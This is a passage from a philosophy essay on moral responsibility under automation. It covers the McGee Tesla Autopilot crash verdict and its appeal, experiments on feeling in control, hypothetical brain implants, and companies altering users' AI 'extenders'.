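McGee admitted that he hadn't been looking. The plaintiffs' own expert accepted that McGee could have been distracted by his phone and crashed even without Autopilot. The evidence against Tesla concerned what it had allowed drivers to do. In its manual, Tesla told drivers to use Autopilot's steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but they could switch it on elsewhere. In three months, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse but did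 not significantly restrict his use of the system.

Tesla's strategy in such cases has been to blame the driver, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. That strategy worked in an earlier trial over a driver who had been drinking. This time, in August 2025, the jury put 33% of the blame on Tesla, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The other 67% fell to McGee. Tesla owed $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. It had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately.

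The plaintiffs' claims included strict liability, which does not require blame, but the verdict also assigned blame. More than four fifths of the award was punitive damages, which are meant to punish.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed. The family told the appeal court in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict and blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

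So far, McGee has taken most of the fault, but Tesla has still been held responsible for the rest. His case is an imperfect test of Elish's idea because he had a good deal of control. He chose his speed and looked away from the road. The delay before the verdict may also have mattered. The jury decided more than six years after the crash and could consider the strikeouts, which nobody at the roadside would have known about. This fits Elish's suggestion that operators fare better when a long inquiry comes before the public assigns blame.

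### Knowing and feeling that one is responsible

McGee testified that he had understood before the crash that detecting a stop sign was his job, not the car's. But according to the plaintiffs, he also believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle. Perhaps a driver can accept responsibility in words while automation weakens the habits that go with it. One man's testimony in a lawsuit is poor evidence for this, since he had reasons to present himself in a certain way.

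Experiments offer some indirect support. People tend to perceive a deliberate action and its effect as closer together in time than they are, and psychologists treat this illusion as a sign that people feel in control. In 2012, Bruno Berberian and colleagues had people supervise a simulated aircraft at different autopilot settings. The illusion weakened as the autopilot did more, and its strength matched how much control participants said they had.

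These people were not driving, however, and feeling in control is different from feeling responsible. A driver may feel that the car was in control and still feel guilty about a crash. Köbis and colleagues' die-roll experiments come closer to moral responsibility, because people were more willing to cheat when a machine worked out how to do it.

If automation does make people feel less responsible, telling them they are responsible may not help much. Each time McGee switched on his car's automatic steering, the car displayed an instruction to keep his hands on the wheel. A rule that leaves the driver responsible may be fair to the victims of a crash, but it will prevent few crashes if drivers don't feel responsible while the car is steering.

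### When an implant acts first

McGee could tell his own movements from the car's, but a brain implant could make that difficult. When the robotic arm in the AI copilot study picked up the wrong block, the paralysed participant's goal was fairly clear, and he could correct the mistake.

Suppose instead that a woman who can't speak has an implant that decodes the words she is about to say and plays them through a loudspeaker. In a heated meeting, the device calls her colleague an idiot. She may have decided to say so, or she may have only thought of the word and been about to reject it, as people often do without anyone knowing. In that case she didn't control the insult, and the device made a private thought public.

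Her colleague can't tell which happened, and she may not be sure herself. If the device gets 98% of her words right and she says 5,000 words a day, it says 100 she didn't intend. She could honestly disown some of them, but she could also lie and disown an insult she meant. A short delay in which she can cancel a word would give her control and a reason to stand by what she lets through, but it would slow her conversations. A delay too short for her to use would be worse than none, because other people would hold her to words she had no real chance to stop.

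Implants that stimulate the brain could change what a person decides. Imagine a man who starts to gamble after his doctor adjusts an implant for depression. He knows what he is doing and nobody is forcing him, so he seems to meet both usual conditions for blame. But if he had never wanted to gamble before, stops when the doctor reverses the adjustment, and is horrified by what he did, the stimulation explains his behaviour better than his character does. He has a good excuse until someone tells him that the implant can have this effect. After that, he is responsible for reporting the urge, and his doctor for responding to it.

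Stimulation might also carry out a decision that the person made long before. Suppose Mari had an implant, instead of a shirt, that calmed her whenever it detected a violent impulse. It would often act before she knew she was angry, so she wouldn't be choosing to stay calm at that moment. But if she had asked for the implant and could switch it off, she would still deserve some credit for staying calm, as a drinker does for staying sober after giving a friend the key to his drinks cabinet. She would deserve much less if a court had forced the implant on her.

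### Changing someone else's extender

At the end of *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person. A thief who takes Otto's cheap notebook also takes much of what Otto knows.

AI extenders make this a practical question, because a company can change thousands of them at once. Suppose the company that makes Riku's helmet removes its sadness detector to save money, and Riku then makes a cheerful joke to a grieving colleague. On Telakivi and colleagues' view, the company has taken away part of his moral agency, and a refund would hardly make up for that. If the company didn't tell him about the change, he also has an excuse for the joke, and the colleague has a complaint against the company.

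This conclusion holds even if the helmet is not part of Riku's mind. A landlord wrongs a tenant who uses a wheelchair by removing her ramp, even though the ramp is not part of her body. The wrong is serious because she depended on the ramp and had no good substitute.

Whether the helmet is part of Riku's mind matters more when the change is an improvement. Suppose an update lets it detect embarrassment as well. If the helmet is only a tool, Riku may be pleasantly surprised. If it is part of his mind, the company has changed how he thinks without asking him. A surgeon who improved a patient's memory during a knee operation would be doing something similar, and most patients would object even if the result was good.

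Companies could tell users what is going to change in an AI system, keep the old version available for a while, and ask permission before altering anything that affects how users judge or decide. A ban on changes would go too far, since companies have to fix faults and can't support every old version forever.

Under Telakivi and colleagues' asymmetric rule, Riku's helmet is part of the agent but Reko's overbearing assistant is not, so a company that withdrew the assistant would not be interfering with Reko himself. But Reko would be out of practice at planning his days, so even a company that was right to withdraw the assistant should give him notice and time to prepare.
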